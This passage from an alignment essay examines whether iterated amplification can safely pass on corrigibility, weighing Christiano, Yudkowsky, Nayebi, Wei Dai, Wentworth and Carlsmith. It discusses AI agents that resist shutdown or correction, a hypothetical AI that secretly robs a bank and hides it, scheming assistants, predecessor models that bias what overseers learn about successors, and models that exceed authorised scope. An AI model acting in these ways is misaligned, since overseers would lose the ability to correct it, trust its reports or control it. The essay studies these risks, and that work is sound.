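Demski and colleagues prove some simple results for agents of this kind, assuming that the outcome depends only on what an agent does and not on how it thinks. For example, a robot that plans to alter its own circuits with a soldering iron could instead pretend to use the iron and then behave as if it had made the change. Both plans lead to the same outcome, so the robot never has a reason to prefer altering itself.

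This works for an agent that chooses its entire policy at once, but no real agent could do that for every situation it might face. If it chooses each action separately, its choices may not add up to the best policy. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button on two occasions, and gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on one occasion, it will press red on the other too, and it would then have a reason to rewrite itself to press green both times.

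To rule this out, the theorem for such agents needs an assumption about how well their choices coordinate. Demski and colleagues admit that the agent then trusts itself because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good. They then try more limited assumptions. One follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, lets the agent mispredict its later choices. Such an error adds to the final result without being multiplied along the way, but it remains an obstacle unless it shrinks to zero as the agent learns.

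Demski and colleagues describe their results as mathematical sketches and say that such theorems have a long way to go before they can yield significant practical advice. H couldn't yet use them to decide whether to trust A[n+1], because H would first have to know that the network follows something like updateless decision theory, and nothing in its training ensures that.

### Whether H runs into the obstacle

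In his blog post *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, Christiano argues that this problem may not need separate treatment. Suppose an AI has H's values, is as good as H at estimating things, and is considering whether to build a particular successor. It can estimate how much good the successor would do, as it would estimate anything else, with no predictable tendency to guess too high or too low. If the design seems too risky, the AI can put it aside or look for a safer one.

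Christiano points out that people have no axiom that their own beliefs are true. They trust themselves, as far as they do, because they have often found themselves to be right. He thinks an AI should treat its own judgement much as it would treat a wise colleague's, as strong but not conclusive evidence. For example, suppose an AI learns that it gives a probability of 49% to the sentence "I give this sentence a probability below 50%". It can then see that the sentence is true, so learning what it believed gives it a reason to change its mind.

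H is in a similar position. H might approve A[n+1] because it did well in tests, the assisted group understood its reasons, and attempts to provoke it into doing harm failed. None of this requires H to assume that whatever A[n+1] concludes is true, so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent H from trusting it. The obstacle could return if H asked A[n] to approve its successor by formal proof in the theory that both models use. Even then, H could accept the theory's theorems as true, for the informal reasons that lead mathematicians to accept arithmetic. The Löbian obstacle therefore fails as an argument for the strict claim.

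People also wanted proofs because a long series of changes requires very high confidence in each one. If an AI makes a billion changes to itself, and each could independently ruin its values, a 90% chance that its values survive them all requires the risk from each change to be no more than about one in ten billion. Testing can't establish a risk that low, but a proof might if it covered the right property.

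Christiano thinks that talk of billions of changes is misleading. Ten improvements of 30% each make a system nearly 14 times as productive (1.3¹⁰ ≈ 13.8), and by then it can redo the earlier work. Developers can collect small changes until together they give a 30% gain. He estimates that this slows progress by less than 25%, which makes sense because developers who wait work at their old speed instead of up to 1.3 times as fast. With only ten changes, a 90% chance that all of them succeed allows each about a 1% chance of failure, and ordinary evidence could plausibly support that much confidence.

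He also gives reasons to expect that developers would notice a bad change. Older versions of a system can monitor the new one, and an unexpected situation is unlikely to disable several different supervisors at once. The worst mistake would change a program's goal while leaving its behavior almost exactly as intended, and he thinks developers can probably avoid such a specific error. He sees no adversary in AI design searching for rare flaws, as an attacker does in computer security.

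That last argument is less convincing for amplification. Christiano was writing about changes that somebody designs, whereas A[n+1] is produced by training. The experiments on subliminal learning show that a student model can pick up its teacher's traits from data in which nobody would notice them. The supervisors may also be very similar. Copies of A[n] have the same blind spots, so successful checks by ten copies may provide little more assurance than a check by one.

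H's evidence also changes as the loop continues. In the first rounds, H can read much of A[1]'s work directly. By round twenty, most of what H knows about the new model comes from the previous one, which chose what to test and wrote the summary. H can still ask for the raw results or bring in an older model for a second opinion. But if A[19] has learned to overlook a certain fault, H may have reasonable grounds for approving an A[20] that has the same fault. There is no mathematical barrier to H trusting the new model, but H needs independent evidence that the old one is describing it fairly.

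Christiano's essay also considers mistakes in standards of reasoning. If the first AI rejects a valid kind of argument that people accept, it might design successors that reject it too, and the mistake could become permanent. Christiano replies that an AI that aims to predict correctly will come to accept whatever reasoning produces correct predictions, just as people have revised logic and mathematics to fit what they found. This seems a good reply for beliefs about the world, but it doesn't help with mistaken values, because an AI that cares too little about flood victims can still predict the flood accurately. For values, H requires each model to accept correction from outside.

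### Corrigibility as the thing to pass on

In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) uses the term broadly. A corrigible AI helps its overseers find out whether they built the right AI, correct any mistakes, stay informed and remain in effective control. It also helps ensure that their future AI systems do the same.

Suppose two models both greatly overestimate how much H hates noise. The first adopts these mistaken preferences as its own goal. It will tend to build successors with the same mistake, and it has a reason to resist correction, since a corrected model would choose noisier transit lines. The second model aims to help H get what H actually wants. Its picture of H is no more accurate, but it knows that H would prefer a better one, so it asks questions and helps train a successor that understands H better.

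Christiano concludes that corrigibility "marks out a broad basin of attraction towards acceptable outcomes". The first model in the loop doesn't have to share H's values exactly, but its values must be close enough to favor being corrected. Later models should then move closer. This is the idea behind the crater that Dewey quoted, applied to a series of AI systems. Christiano also compares the series to people walking along the bottom of a ravine, where the slopes guide them back, instead of along a balance beam that they could fall off at any moment.

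Christiano doesn't think a corrigible AI needs carefully balanced incentives. In his view, it shuts down when its human overseer presses the button because the overseer wants it to at that moment. He also thinks such wishes are easy to predict. An AI doesn't need a detailed model of its overseer to know that the overseer objects to being deceived, and its predictions should improve as it becomes more intelligent. Yudkowsky suggested that this seems easy only from a human point of view. Christiano answered that working out whether an agent is being misled is fairly easy compared with inventing the deception.

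In Christiano's version, the AI accepts correction because H prefers that it does. If it instead had long-term goals of its own and cooperated with H only because their goals happened to agree, a slight difference between those goals could make them adversaries.

Christiano says corrigibility is an important part of his optimism about amplification. A large group's values may drift as the human overseer adds more capable assistants, but the group will keep trying to notice and reverse the drift unless it is large enough to destroy the group's corrigibility. He wrote that he should have argued from the start that each round preserves corrigibility, rather than the vaguer property he had called "benign". This makes the inductive step easier, because a model can differ from the overseer in many small ways and still pass on corrigibility. He admitted that his account was "still not quite right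 and not at all formal".

### How small losses build up

A toy calculation shows how much depends on the strength of the correction. Let dₙ be the distance between what A[n] aims for and what H would want, on an invented scale where the model stops accepting correction once the distance exceeds 10. Each round of training adds a new error of 2. During the round, H and the assistants remove a fraction c of the error that had built up before. Then

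dₙ₊₁ = (1 − c)dₙ + 2

If they correct nothing, the distance reaches 10 after five rounds. If they remove half of the old error each round, the distance levels off at 2/c = 4, and the loop can continue indefinitely. If they remove only a tenth, the distance would level off at 20, but the model leaves the safe region in round seven. So the models must be disposed to seek correction, and they and H must also find and repair errors faster than training adds them.

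The new errors may also grow as the models take on harder work. Suppose they start at 2 and increase by 30% each round. If H and the assistants remove half of the old error each round, the distance passes 10 in the sixth round. Even if they removed all of it, the new error alone would exceed 10 in the eighth. Better assistants therefore have to make training more accurate as well as repair earlier errors. Christiano has a reason to expect this, because more capable models should predict H's wishes better, but he has no measurement of how the two rates compare.

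A sudden jump in error is a different danger. If the distance has settled at 4 and one round adds an extra error of 7, the model ends up outside the region where it helps with its own correction. Suppose each round has a 1% chance of such a jump. The chance of avoiding one over ten rounds is then 90%. Ten improvements of 30% give a 14-fold gain. With improvements of 10%, which Christiano and colleagues thought would be enough, the same gain takes 28 rounds, and the chance of avoiding a jump falls to 75%. Smaller steps may be easier to check, but more of them are needed. Engels and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their estimates for chains of overseers.

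Christiano accepts that some small changes to a mind would push it out of the region, and says the task is to build agents for which such changes are unlikely. He also grants that corrigibility learned from examples may fail in unfamiliar situations, like anything else an AI learns. To prevent this, he relies on worst-case training, as he does in the distillation step.

### Yudkowsky's objection

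Yudkowsky believes that corrigibility conflicts with goal-directed reasoning. An agent that wants to fetch coffee can't do so if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stay on. Nearly every other goal would give it the same reason.

Adjusting the rewards doesn't easily solve this. If the agent gets 10 points for delivering the coffee and none for shutting down, it gains by keeping people away from the off switch. If shutting down is worth 12 points, it gains by getting someone to press the switch. If both are worth 10, it has no reason to interfere, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working or to build one into its successor. According to Yudkowsky, researchers at MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to make them do it.

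He allows that training might make a model behave corrigibly in the situations it was trained on. But he expects a more capable model to handle new situations with the general methods that make it good at achieving goals, and those methods favour resisting correction. He compares this to training a system that has learned arithmetic to give a wrong answer to one particular sum. The exception conflicts with everything else the system has learned, so it probably won't last when the problems change. Some reasons to resist may also occur only to very capable systems, in which case the problem would not show up in the early rounds of amplification.

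If Yudkowsky is right, the distance in the toy calculation stays small for many rounds and then jumps. Christiano's main reply is that the argument concerns agents with a different kind of goal from the agent in his scheme. His agent acts on H's current preferences, which include being able to switch it off, rather than trying to get coffee for its own sake. Arguments that AI systems will protect their goals usually treat an agent with preferences about its own goals as an odd exception, but Christiano suspects that powerful AI will normally have such preferences, as people do.

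Yudkowsky and Christiano agree that corrigible behaviour may have a simple core, but disagree about whether people have to write it down. Yudkowsky doesn't want to rely on corrigibility until it is simple enough for people to formalise and check, because an AI might learn a principle that looks harmless and later reinterpret it when it is more intelligent. Christiano expects corrigibility to be part of how the AI reasons, learned from people who supervise the individual steps, rather than an explicit principle the AI consults. He thought developers could already write code that was reasonably likely to solve the problem, "though not knowably". He saw about a 50% chance of finding, in advance, a clean concept of corrigibility that plays an important role in analysing AI systems.

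The objection is strongest for a system that developers train to get results over long periods. Such a system learns to keep obstacles out of the way, and an overseer can be an obstacle. The basic amplification loop trains a model to reproduce answers that H and the group would give, which puts less pressure on it to pursue results of its own. Developers lose some of this advantage if they add training on outcomes to keep up with competitors. Yudkowsky's demand for a formal account supports the ordering claim more than the strict one, since Christiano concedes with "though not knowably" that the loop might be safe before anyone could show that it was.

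### Formal guarantees for correctable agents

Researchers have kept looking for an account that people could check. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) presents what he calls the first implementable framework for corrigibility with provable guarantees over many steps when the agent can observe only part of its surroundings. Common training methods combine everything people want from a model into one learned score, so a large enough gain on a task might outweigh disobedience. Nayebi keeps the values separate and ranks obedience and limits on the agent's impact above its task.

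For example, suppose an agent loses 100 points if it disobeys an instruction to stop, and no task can earn it more than 10. The agent will then stop however many points its task is worth. In the coffee example, the task was hard to balance against the switch, but here obeying the switch always outweighs the task.

One of Nayebi's theorems covers agents that create other agents, which is the case closest to amplification. It bounds the probability that an imperfectly trained agent violates any of the safety properties, provided the agent has learned each of the separate values with a mean-squared error of at most ε and its planning is within ε of optimal.

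This is more specific than a hope that corrigibility will survive, and it doesn't require perfect training. But H would have to know ε, which a mean-squared error doesn't determine. An error of 0.0001 could mean that a learned value is off by 0.01 everywhere, or that it is off by 10 on one input in a million and exactly right on the rest. A successor that works on new kinds of questions may meet the bad inputs more often than the tests did. H would also need a model whose values are separate from the planner that uses them, which ordinary distillation doesn't provide.

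Nayebi also proves a limit. If an attacker can modify an agent arbitrarily, no general procedure can decide whether the modified agent will ever violate corrigibility. Such a procedure would also solve the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which Alan Turing showed to be unsolvable in general. Engineers can still choose designs that are easier to verify, and Nayebi shows that a fast randomised procedure can certify safety over a limited number of steps. For H, that suggests approving a model for a fixed job and then checking it again, instead of trying to approve everything it might ever do.

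Nayebi's framework relies partly on the mathematics of agency, since its theorems concern what a planner with certain values will do. This is a reason to look for theory. However, the framework doesn't require a solution to the Löbian obstacle or a complete description of good reasoning, so someone could use it while most of MIRI's agenda remained unfinished.

### What an AI might think of its successor

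Like H, an AI may have reason to doubt its successor. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2026) applies familiar arguments about the danger of AI to humans to an AI deciding whether to improve itself. If the AI can't be sure that a more capable system will share its goals, that system might act against it, even if the system began as an improved version of the AI. Salib argues that AI systems able to improve themselves will probably recognise this risk and choose not to. He accepts that some might lack the ability to see the danger, and that others might solve the alignment problem and improve themselves safely.

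This would be reassuring if the main danger were an AI that rewrites itself without permission. But in amplification, H decides whether to train a successor, so a reluctant A[n] can't simply decline to have one. If A[n] is corrigible, its doubts are a useful warning to H. If it has aims of its own, it has a motive to make A[n+1] share them, or to persuade H to delay. It would have opportunities to do either, because it helps produce the training examples and check the result. A refusal to help with a successor is therefore hard to interpret unless H already knows whether A[n] is trustworthy.

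Successive commercial models can improve in one respect while becoming harder to check. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra broke safety rules less often than its predecessor but that its reasoning was harder to monitor. An overseer who counted only violations would trust Astra more, despite having less evidence from its reasoning.

Suppose a developer's tests showed that its next model did not reliably stay within the scope users had authorised, and the developer decided not to release it. Staying within that scope is part of corrigibility in Christiano's sense, because people can't remain in control of a system that extends its own permissions.

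Such a decision would fit both Christiano's view that developers can judge successors on evidence and Yudkowsky's expectation that corrigibility will get harder to maintain as models become more capable. One model would not be enough to choose between these views, so researchers would have to give several generations of models the same tests and measure whether violations become more common after adjusting for harder tasks and wider permissions.

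If the overseer, H, rejects a successor, the process also stops at the old model. H could train A[n+1] again, but if H doesn't know why the first attempt went wrong, a second one that passes the same tests may only have learned to pass them. H would have to find the cause of the failure and then test the new model in situations that weren't used in its training.

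## Philosophical errors in the human being amplified

H's tests of a new model and reasons for rejecting one depend on H's own idea of a good decision. If that idea is mistaken, even a loop that works perfectly will pass the mistake on to every later model. Amplification might also help H notice the mistake, because a person with thousands of assistants can examine far more arguments than a person alone. But H would have to notice it before acting on it irreversibly.

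### The argument from philosophical difficulty

Wei Dai (2019) claims in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* that a good long-term future depends on getting many philosophical questions right, and that people find these questions very hard. At first he could think of only three ways to succeed. People could answer all the important questions in advance and build the answers into an AI. They could come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and build that understanding into an AI. Or the AI could learn philosophical reasoning from people, perhaps by simulating them. Amplification takes the third approach, since the models learn to reason as H does.

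He later added two routes suggested by others. In the first, humanity would stop technological progress after building AI but before settling space, then spend thousands or millions of years on the philosophical questions. In the second, AI systems would remain corrigible to their users, some of whom would care enough about philosophy to reach good answers eventually. He thinks something is likely to go wrong on every route because of human weaknesses, competition and poor coordination.

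A commenter replied that lists of the only possible ways to do something usually reflect a lack of imagination. For example, Soviet physicists rejected an approach to quantum theory for years because it contained a mathematical inconsistency. That approach later produced the most precise theory in physics, although the inconsistency remains. AI alignment might similarly succeed without resolving every philosophical difficulty. The comparison is encouraging, but physicists could test the flawed theory by experiment, and H would have no such test for whether a theory of value was good enough.

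Another commenter asked whether people need these answers for a pretty good future or only for the best possible one. Wei Dai accepted there was a significant chance of getting lucky, but did not think anyone should rely on it. Forethought, a research organisation, lists a related question among the topics of its interview with him: whether a good future requires people to converge on philosophical answers or only to design good institutions. If good institutions are enough, H's philosophical mistakes matter less, as long as H can't override them.

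### An overseer who can be led astray

Wei Dai thinks researchers shouldn't assume that the person whose judgement is being amplified is safe. Machine learning systems often fail on inputs that are unlike their training data or designed to fool them, and he sees no reason to expect human values to be free of similar faults. A well-meaning AI could trigger these faults by giving people power faster than their moral development could keep up.

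He gives the example of someone who discovers that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. Is it all right to shut the game down? Does it matter if the player saves it first but never plans to resume it, or if identical creatures are living in other copies of the game? Always leaving the game on isn't a safe answer, because the computer might do more good running something else.

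One commenter trusted instinct more than reflection in such cases, arguing that if a grand theory implies that people must kill a whole class of their fellow citizens, the feeling that this is wrong is a useful check on it. Wei Dai answered that experience has trained people's instincts on a narrow range of situations, so they may be unreliable outside it. He later suggested using instinct and reflection as checks on each other. That seems sensible for a person with time to think, but an overseer of many models might have to answer thousands of strange questions a day.

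Christiano would protect against manipulation by showing each helper only short, simple messages. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Wei Dai argues that this also keeps H from using knowledge that H needs. A good translator can't write down everything they know about translating, and can use most of that knowledge only when looking at the whole sentence. H's sense of how to help people without taking control away from them may work the same way. Christiano had proposed accepting some loss of ability, in effect replacing H with an overseer who can respond only to the billion most common queries. Wei Dai expects such an overseer to take requests too literally and miss ambiguities.

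The group could try to recover the lost knowledge from books or other people, but it would face the same problem. Large pieces of information may corrupt the people who handle them, while small pieces leave out too much. He concludes that there is no clear way to learn corrigibility safely.

Christiano thinks many of the resulting mistakes would be tolerable. Suppose a user asks an AI to make some money, and it secretly hacks into a bank because it doesn't know the user would object. He calls this a failure of competence. The AI would be incorrigible if it hid the theft because it knew the user would otherwise correct it. He expects a competent system to avoid the first kind of mistake, and doesn't think one such mistake would stop the AI from seeking correction.

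The difference between a corrigible and an incorrigible question can be subtle. Christiano described helpers who first ask what the user wants and then ask, "What behavior is best according to those values?" He later explained that the second question is dangerous because it treats the helpers' guess about the user's values as final, so the best plan may include stopping the user from interfering. The helpers should instead ask what they ought to do given that this is their best guess about the user's values. They then have a reason to find out more and to reject any plan that takes away the user's control.

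Wei Dai and another reader both misunderstood the original example, even though they had studied the scheme closely. Christiano also admitted he didn't know exactly what an overseer should do to be corrigible. He expected that suitable advice to the human overseers and good enough training would keep the dangerous version of the question out. That might work without a formal theory, but only if someone knows what advice to give.

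### A permanent claim on a river

An invented example shows how a confusion about decisions can do lasting damage in one step. Two cities share a river and divide 100 units of water in each dry year. Each city is about to install a permanent control system, and each has an overseer who takes advice from copies of the same model. A city can either leave its system free to negotiate or build it to always demand 80 units and shut down the shared waterworks if it gets less.

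If neither city makes the fixed demand, each gets 50. If only one makes it, that city gets 80 and the other accepts 20. If both make it, the waterworks shut down and both get nothing.

H, the overseer in one city, asks how likely the other city is to make the fixed demand. The assistants study past disputes between cities and answer 10%. H then works out the average amount of water that each choice would bring:

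Fixed demand: 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 0 = 72

Free to negotiate: 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 20 = 47

H approves the fixed demand, which nobody can later withdraw. The other overseer gets the same advice from the same model, does the same calculation and approves it too, so neither city gets any water in a dry year again.

H mistakenly used the same 10% probability for both choices. H needed the probability that the other city would make the demand *given* each choice. If the two overseers always decide alike, the fixed demand brings 0 and negotiation brings 50.

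This is similar to the reasoning that leads an agent to defect against its own copy in the prisoner's dilemma. A careful causal decision theorist might avoid it here. They could notice that they want to make the demand, infer that the other overseer probably does too, and raise the 10%. Above 60%, negotiating has the higher average even in H's original calculation. The example therefore doesn't refute causal decision theory, but it shows how an overseer who has never thought about linked decisions can go badly wrong.

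A thousand more assistants could check the arithmetic and the record of past disputes and find no error in either. A debate might not help, because a debater wins by convincing H, and H may find it absurd that a choice in one city is evidence about a choice in another. The extra assistants could make things worse by finding a more secure way to stop anyone from withdrawing the demand. H needs to ask a different question, such as what happens when two copies of the model advise opposite sides, and a single trial run would have revealed the problem.

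### Formalising the overseer's competence

The 2018 post *My take on agent foundations* proposes that MIRI's research is an attempt to specify "metaphilosophical competence", the competence that would protect a reasoner from errors of this sort. It would include being able to tell whether an agent will avoid catastrophes or get stuck in an error it can never reason its way out of. People have only vague ideas of these properties now, but their idea of mathematical proof was once vague too, and defining it formally taught them a great deal about logic.

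The post's main example is the logical induction criterion, which it treats as an exact test of whether a reasoner avoids getting permanently stuck. Assistants who assessed an endless series of river disputes would fail the test if they always gave the fixed demand a 10% chance while cities made that demand 60% of the time.

However, H made only one decision, and a reasoner can meet the criterion and still get that one wrong. The criterion also tests beliefs, not how someone uses them. The 10% figure was accurate for past disputes, but H put it in the wrong place in a calculation. To catch that error, H would need the decision theory part of MIRI's agenda, which has produced no comparable criterion.

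Wei Dai objected in the comments that the proposal misused the word "metaphilosophy", which normally means the study of what philosophy is and how people do it. In his view, MIRI does philosophy to work out subjects such as decision theory and logical uncertainty, and even if it solved every open problem on its agenda, it couldn't create an AI that was good at philosophy. In the river example, H might learn from MIRI's theory which probability to use, but the theory wouldn't prepare H to decide whether the creatures in the computer game have rights.

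The reply was that there is no sharp line between rationality and skill at philosophy. On this view, philosophy is like science, except that its data are people's intuitions about what concepts should mean, which are few and unreliable. For example, Garrabrant and colleagues began with a list of properties that good reasoning about logical uncertainty ought to have, and found a criterion that fits most of them. Wei Dai thought this view was plausible but wasn't convinced by the arguments for it. Other objections were that different people start from different intuitions, and that somebody could discover a method for doing philosophy but be unable to carry it out efficiently. Wei Dai's point seems right about MIRI's published agenda, because a correct decision theory would remove some of H's errors without giving H a general ability to find the rest.

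In *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, Ruthenis tries to describe that general ability, defining philosophical reasoning as finding concepts that divide a subject into parts people can study separately. For instance, once someone knows what trees are generally like, studying one tree teaches them little about another. In the river example, H treated the two cities' decisions as separate, but they are separate only once H accounts for the model that advised both. Ruthenis has no procedure for finding such concepts reliably, and suspects that people do it partly by trial and error. Ruthenis counts agent foundations among the fields that haven't yet found such concepts.

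The commenter who denied that MIRI's research was meant for verification argued that developers need to understand what they are building. This is a better defence of agent foundations than the idea of a formal test. An overseer who understood linked decisions would have known to ask whether the other city was using the same model, without proving anything about the model.

Christiano distinguished the overseers who train a model to reason corrigibly from the users whose wishes it later serves. He said that sufficiently successful work on agent foundations could make the overseers' role unnecessary. Without such work, he thought developers would have to train overseers well and use them in ways that tolerate their remaining faults, most of which can't be removed.

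### Whether the hard questions can wait

Christiano does not think H has to settle the hard questions before starting. In *Corrigibility*, he expects a corrigible AI to help people clarify their preferences, so they can return to a question when they understand it better. Until then, they mainly have to avoid mistakes that would prevent them from returning to it.

In a 2018 discussion, one participant guessed that fewer than 100 living people could have their abilities multiplied a quadrillion times and still be more likely than not to avoid an irreversible catastrophe. The participant thought most people would get stuck in some error without knowing it. A religious leader with that much power, for example, might keep the whole world religious forever. Christiano replied that more than 1% of people would let the world continue its present course of debate and reflection. In a world of eight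 billion people, that would be at least 80 million, or 800,000 times the other estimate.

Neither figure rests on evidence, and the lower one was only a weakly held intuition. But Christiano is right that someone can leave a question open without being good at answering it. If H had insisted that the fixed demand expire after two years, the cities would have lost some water and then learned from it, even if H's theory of decisions was wrong.

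Wei Dai doubts that a cautious attitude is enough, because people can want to avoid risk without knowing how. A corrigible AI also has to ask its users about things it's unsure of, and some questions might damage the users' values. Rohin Shah suggested that the AI could hold back potentially damaging questions until it and its overseers had worked out which ones were harmful. This plan is reasonable if the AI can recognise a suspicious question before anyone knows what makes it harmful. Shah also said that people might run into the same damaging questions without AI.

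Waiting can also do harm. If the other city is certain to make its demand next week unless H's city does so first, H's city loses 60 units in every dry year by waiting, the difference between 80 and 20. *The limits of corrigibility* adds that, except in a few simple cases, a strong form of corrigibility depends on working out what people value, and that this matters more as an AI's decisions become more powerful and longer-lasting. An AI can easily leave tomorrow's bus timetable open. But if it manages a river for a century, any choice about dams will close off some possibilities, so it has to know which ones people care about keeping.

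### Which errors cannot wait

H can postpone correcting an error if H will still be able to find and fix it later. If H gives too little weight to shorter commutes, the city can change the bus routes later. Even deciding the moral status of the creatures in the game can wait if the player saves the game and keeps the file. But H can't postpone correcting an error about which steps are reversible. H also can't safely postpone learning to tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones, because a persuasive bad argument could change the standards H would later use to judge it.

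Errors about commitment are especially hard to leave for later, as recent work on updateless decision-making shows. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen in advance, but at that point it may not have thought of some important possibility. Open-minded updatelessness lets the agent revise its plan when it discovers such a possibility, or a better principle for setting its initial probabilities. It then follows the policy it would have chosen if it had known this from the start.

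With such a rule, H's control system could withdraw the fixed demand after discovering that both cities had used the same model. But the rule would weaken the demand as a bargaining tactic, because the other city might hold out, hoping that H's system would withdraw it. An overseer who misunderstood the situation could therefore reject the safer design because it seemed to get less water.

Such a rule can still lock in a mistake. Suppose an AI commits itself to doing whatever the wisest version of its original self would have wanted, and defines "wisest" partly by its original way of setting probabilities. If it later concludes that probabilities are the wrong way to represent uncertainty, it is still bound to the old method. A broader rule would permit any revision that a wiser version of the AI would endorse, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of "wiser". One proposal is to look for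 the simplest definition that would be good enough to lock in, but it is unclear how anyone would recognise that definition.

H can avoid many of these problems by refusing to approve permanent commitments, which doesn't require a theory of agency. The claim that the theory must come first is stronger when refusing would put H at a serious disadvantage, as it does when rivals are ready to commit first. H then has to decide what a system may bind itself to, and when it may revise its decisions, before letting it negotiate.

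## Leaving the theory to the amplified assistants

If H needs a theory of decisions before letting a strong system negotiate, weaker systems might be able to supply it. H could run the loop for a few rounds, stop while people can still supervise the models closely, and set the models to work on the theory. Similarly, according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, AI companies have effectively admitted that they will have to hand AI safety work to AI once it can improve itself.

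Written out, the argument has five steps:

1. A few rounds of amplification can produce assistants that do research on agency about as well as the best human researchers.
2. H can make those assistants safe enough to use without a finished theory of agency.
3. H can recognise a correct theory among the ones they propose.
4. The theory arrives before anyone builds a system that would be dangerous without it.
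5. H can use the theory to make later rounds safe.

The second step can hold even if the strict claim is true of strong systems, since people can check much of a weak assistant's work directly. The third step is the weakest. If the assistants aren't good enough at research, H will probably notice that they produce nothing useful. But if H accepts a wrong theory, everything will seem to have gone well, and H will build the later rounds on that theory.

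Suppose H asks for a decision theory before installing the water-control system on the river. Some assistants propose a theory that treats the two overseers' choices as linked and recommends negotiating. Others propose one that treats the choices as separate and recommends the fixed demand. In both theories, every theorem follows from the definitions. If H still finds the idea of linked choices absurd, H will wrongly pick the second theory because of the same blind spot that made H need help.

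### The client's ignorance

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, Wentworth (2023) argues that people usually fail when they hand over thinking they couldn't do themselves. He starts from a comic video in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains that this is impossible, and the client concludes that it is possible in principle. An expert who wants the client's money might deliver something that looks right.

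Wentworth's AI example uses GPT-3. Someone asks the model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed. The model only predicts what text would usually follow such a question, so its answer has nothing to do with whether the plan is good. Researchers look inside the model and correctly report that it isn't trying to deceive anyone, and their boss therefore trusts the answer. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler.

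The client also has to choose the expert. With AI, this means choosing which behaviour to train, and people who can't tell expert work on alignment from confident nonsense will reward both. Since they don't notice the mistake, they can't fix it by trying again.

Better tools would help a little. Wentworth recalls a story about an aeroplane with identical levers for the flaps and landing gear, side by side. Pilots kept retracting the landing gear as they came in to land, until someone put a small rubber wheel on one lever. But whoever designs such an aid has to know which mistake it should prevent. He therefore mainly advises people to learn more themselves about aligning systems much smarter than humans, and he expects even a partial understanding to help. This demands less than the ordering claim does, because H would only need to know enough about agency to question the assistants well.

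A reviewer of the post replied that checking an idea is easier than coming up with it. If this were mostly false, someone who fully solved alignment would be no better at convincing others than someone with a wrong solution. This is a good reply, and it also raises a problem for people who want humans to finish the theory first, because a human-written theory of agency doesn't help much if nobody can recognise that it is correct. The reviewer still thought Wentworth had a point about reckless developers, who might ask their own AI for a plan and then follow it with too much confidence.

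Checking also has to be very accurate if the assistants produce many theories. Suppose they propose 100, one of which is correct, and H accepts a correct theory 90% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time. On average, H accepts 0.9 correct theories and 9.9 wrong ones, so a theory that H accepts has only about an 8% chance of being correct. To raise this to 90%, H would have to accept no more than about one in a thousand of the wrong theories. Judges can be much less accurate in a human field that produces one serious proposal every few years.

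### Judging the work or the worker

Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, makes the fullest case for the reversed order. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he recommends aiming first for AI that can safely do every part of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He calls this an "alignment MVP", after "minimum viable product". An aligned superintelligence would count as an alignment MVP, so the MVP can't be harder to build. If people could build an aligned superintelligence unaided, they could also build one with an MVP's help.

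The comparison is sound, but it doesn't show that people can do either job. Carlsmith observes that older plans often relied on a "seed AI" that would stay aligned while improving itself, which is also a form of automated alignment research. He suspects that many opponents of automation mainly want people to solve more of the problem before automation begins.

He says H can evaluate research by examining either the research itself or the process that produced it. We usually have good evidence that a human colleague is trying to do good work and not just to please us. Such evidence is harder to get about an AI, so H has to examine its results more carefully.

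One approach is to train an assistant to imitate a trusted researcher, whom Carlsmith calls Bob, so well that it acts like Bob even where nobody can check the results. Amplification relies on much the same hope, and the problems of inexact copying apply here too. Suitable researchers to imitate are also scarce. Alignment is a young field with few experts and few examples of good work, and the experts disagree about which examples are good.

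How well H can examine the research itself depends on its subject. Some research aims to improve a number, such as how often a model gives false answers. In experimental science, people also have to judge which experiments were worth running and what the results mean, but they can make predictions and test them. Carlsmith uses the term "conceptual research" for subjects where neither experiments nor proofs can settle a question, so people can only think and argue. His standard example is philosophy. People have often failed to agree in such subjects, and he thinks that makes it risky to rely on their judgement.

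He counts both work on the nature of agency and intelligence and the early papers on amplification and debate as conceptual. So H's reasons for trusting the loop are partly conceptual, which is the kind people find hardest to check.

His solution is to automate experimental research first. Assistants could run huge numbers of experiments on oversight methods, on how models behave outside their training, and on what happens inside them. People would then use the improved methods to check conceptual work. He is cautiously optimistic that reaching an alignment MVP requires no major conceptual advance. If it does, he accepts that help with that advance has to come from elsewhere, because the alignment MVP wouldn't exist yet.

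A theory of agency may not have to be purely conceptual. Carlsmith points out that relativity was a conceptual advance that made testable predictions. A theory of linked decisions might predict when two debaters will collude, and researchers could test this on current models. A theory that passed many such tests would deserve some trust, whoever wrote it. It would deserve less trust about systems far more capable than those it was tested on, which is where, on the strict claim, H needs it most.

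All of this gets harder if the assistants are scheming, that is, secretly pursuing their own aims. Carlsmith hopes to prevent that, or to use assistants that have no long-term goals. If neither worked, he would consider briefly taking research from possible schemers, but only research that people could check very thoroughly. He is more willing to rely on them for experiments and proofs than for conceptual work, so a theory of agency would be one of the last things to ask them for.

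### Mistakes that get past reviewers

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that the plan could fail even if no assistant schemes. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, helped to devise debate. Training on human approval teaches assistants to avoid the mistakes that reviewers catch, so the remaining mistakes are the ones reviewers miss. Assistants may also make mistakes that wouldn't occur to a person. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a research agent that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which could alert the model that it is being tested.

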